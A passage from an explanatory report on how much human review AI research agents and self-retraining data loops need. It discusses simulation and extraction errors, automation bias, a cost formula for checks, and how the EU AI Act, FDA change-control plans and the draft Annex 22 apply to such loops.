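For a second attempt, the researchers gave the agent a paper on the method and required initial simulations of at least 20 picoseconds. The new model scored 0.098, which looks worse, but its test now included the jumps. The flaw in the first attempt came from the choice of simulation length, so a person approving the plan could have stopped the attempt before it ran.

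The same agent estimated the temperature at which the crystal loses its electrical order as 230 ± 35 K. Its data showed more order at 350 K than at 300 K, which is physically implausible and suggests that the simulations had not settled. After the researchers required the agent to check first whether the simulations had settled, it reported 261 ± 10 K and needed eight steps instead of 17. Each comparison uses only one run before the change and one after, and a narrower uncertainty doesn't prove the second answer right. Still, a short instruction takes little effort to add, and the agent can follow it in every later run.

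People can also help before extraction starts, by writing the prompt. Romanov and colleagues gave seven models either an expert's extraction prompt or one that each model had written for itself. All seven did worse with their own prompts. GPT-5.5, the best of them, fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. When research agents also had to find the papers, the best agent recovered only 54% of the 19 references that experts had used.

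*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Its system can write a paper alone or let a person step in at any stage, and a language model judged the papers strong in both modes. We can learn little from that judgment about whether human review removed errors, because a polished paper can be based on faulty code.

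An approval signature does not reliably show that anyone caught the errors. *Seasonal Initiation of Hemodialysis*, a hospital study that used Claude for data cleaning and statistics, reports that a second audit during revision found two coding errors in the original analysis. The authors reviewed all the AI-assisted output, but their statement does not identify who made or found the errors.

### When people trust the output too much

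A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may adopt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The effect may be smaller in record checking, because comparing a number with a page takes less judgement than rating a scan. But reviewers still need judgement to decide whether a value belongs to the right material and conditions.

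Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a person checking 300 records also missed 30% of the errors, finding none would put the upper limit on the true error rate at about 1.4%, instead of the 1.0% for someone who misses nothing. As an extractor improves and its errors become rarer, people could therefore be more likely to miss the ones that remain.

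Both problems have practical remedies. The reviewer can read the value from the paper before seeing the record. The operators can plant known errors among the records, as they would to test an automatic check, and count how many the reviewer finds.

### The case for less review

Much of what people review is irrelevant. For every result that Romanov and colleagues wanted, the models returned between 1.9 and 3.6 extra entries, depending on the model. Reviewers could spend most of their time discarding correct but unneeded numbers.

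The two scientists who applied the reporting criteria in that study also disagreed with each other, in 20.9% of cases overall and in half of the cases about functional tests. On average, the models agreed with an individual scientist 81.1% of the time, slightly more often than the two scientists agreed with each other. When experts can't agree, adding a reviewer may replace one defensible reading with another.

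Human reference data also contain errors. In the calcium dataset, the models also revealed magnesium concentrations matched to the wrong measurements. In the eye study, the original human analysis violated an assumption of its statistical method and did not account for patients who contributed data from both eyes. The agent repeated these faults when left alone, but it ran the relevant diagnostic checks in 17 of 18 runs when the team asked for them.

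A rough calculation shows where review is worth the time. A check pays for itself if

p × d × q × L > t,

where p is the chance that the record is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, q the chance that the error would waste an experiment, L the time that experiment takes, and t the time for the check. Take p = 3%, d = 80% and an experiment that costs a working day of 480 minutes. For an ordinary record with q = 1%, the check saves about 0.1 minutes on average, so spending a minute on it is a poor bargain. If the record is the reason for the next experiment, q is close to 1 and the check saves more than 11 minutes. The formula leaves out the harm that a stored error does in later cycles, so it undervalues review in a loop that retrains on its own data.

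Romanov and colleagues propose that experts define the question, sources and standard of evidence, models repeat the extraction, and people review contested, context-dependent or high-impact cases. This seems a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, provided they also check a random sample of the records on which the models agree, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

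Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that outputs which may be biased feed into the system's later work, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article doesn't specify an error rate or a test. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated output.

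Neither duty applies yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

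Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a system rewrites its own tools, it could be hard to tell when its design has changed. Separately, under Article 43(4) of the Act, a learning system does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance.

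These questions don't arise for most research loops because the Act doesn't cover them. In the copy of the Act kept by ETO, a policy research project at Georgetown University, Article 2(6) excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act, still contains the Article 2(8) exclusion.

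A general research assistant that a company sells to laboratories may fall outside the research exemption because of the word "solely". But it doesn't become high-risk just because scientists use it, so Article 15(4) would still not apply.

### Rules for medical devices and medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company get advance approval for planned changes to a medical device. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers automatic updates as well as those that people make.

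Under this approach, people review the procedure for evaluating changes in advance instead of reviewing each change. It suits a loop with a narrow task and a trustworthy test. But if the test data contain the same mistake as the training data, a model can meet every condition in the plan and still be wrong.

The EU's draft Annex 22, which the European Commission published for consultation in July 2025, takes a stricter approach to AI in medicine manufacturing. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input, and it rules out generative AI and language models. In less critical uses, a qualified person must ensure the output is suitable. The draft is not binding, but a factory loop that retrained itself while deciding whether to release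 a medicine would plainly conflict with it.

### Loops outside the rules

The effect of these texts on a particular loop depends mainly on its use.

| Loop | AI Act, Article 15(4) | FDA change plan | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University loop that searches for polymers | Exempt as research | No | No |
| AI company's loop that improves an unreleased model | Exempt before release | No | No |
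| Loop that tunes a book recommender | Not high-risk | No | No |
| Loop that picks drug molecules to synthesise | Exempt if built solely for research | No | No, it comes before manufacturing |
| Diagnostic device that retrains in hospitals | From August 2028, if classed as high-risk | Available for US sales | No |
| Model that decides whether to release a batch of medicine | Not high-risk for that reason alone | No | Yes, and it could not learn during use |

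The first four rows cover nearly all the loops and partial loops described so far, including those that extract data, search for materials and improve training code. None of these three sets of rules requires the people who operate such loops to check a random sample, record provenance or have a person approve a new tool. Journals, funders and employers may ask for these steps, and ordinary laws on laboratory safety and data protection still apply.

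An exempt loop can still supply data to a product that is not exempt. Once the high-risk duties begin, Article 10 of the AI Act will require training data for such products to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A company that trains a diagnostic model on a research loop's database would then be responsible for records that nobody had to check when the loop stored them.
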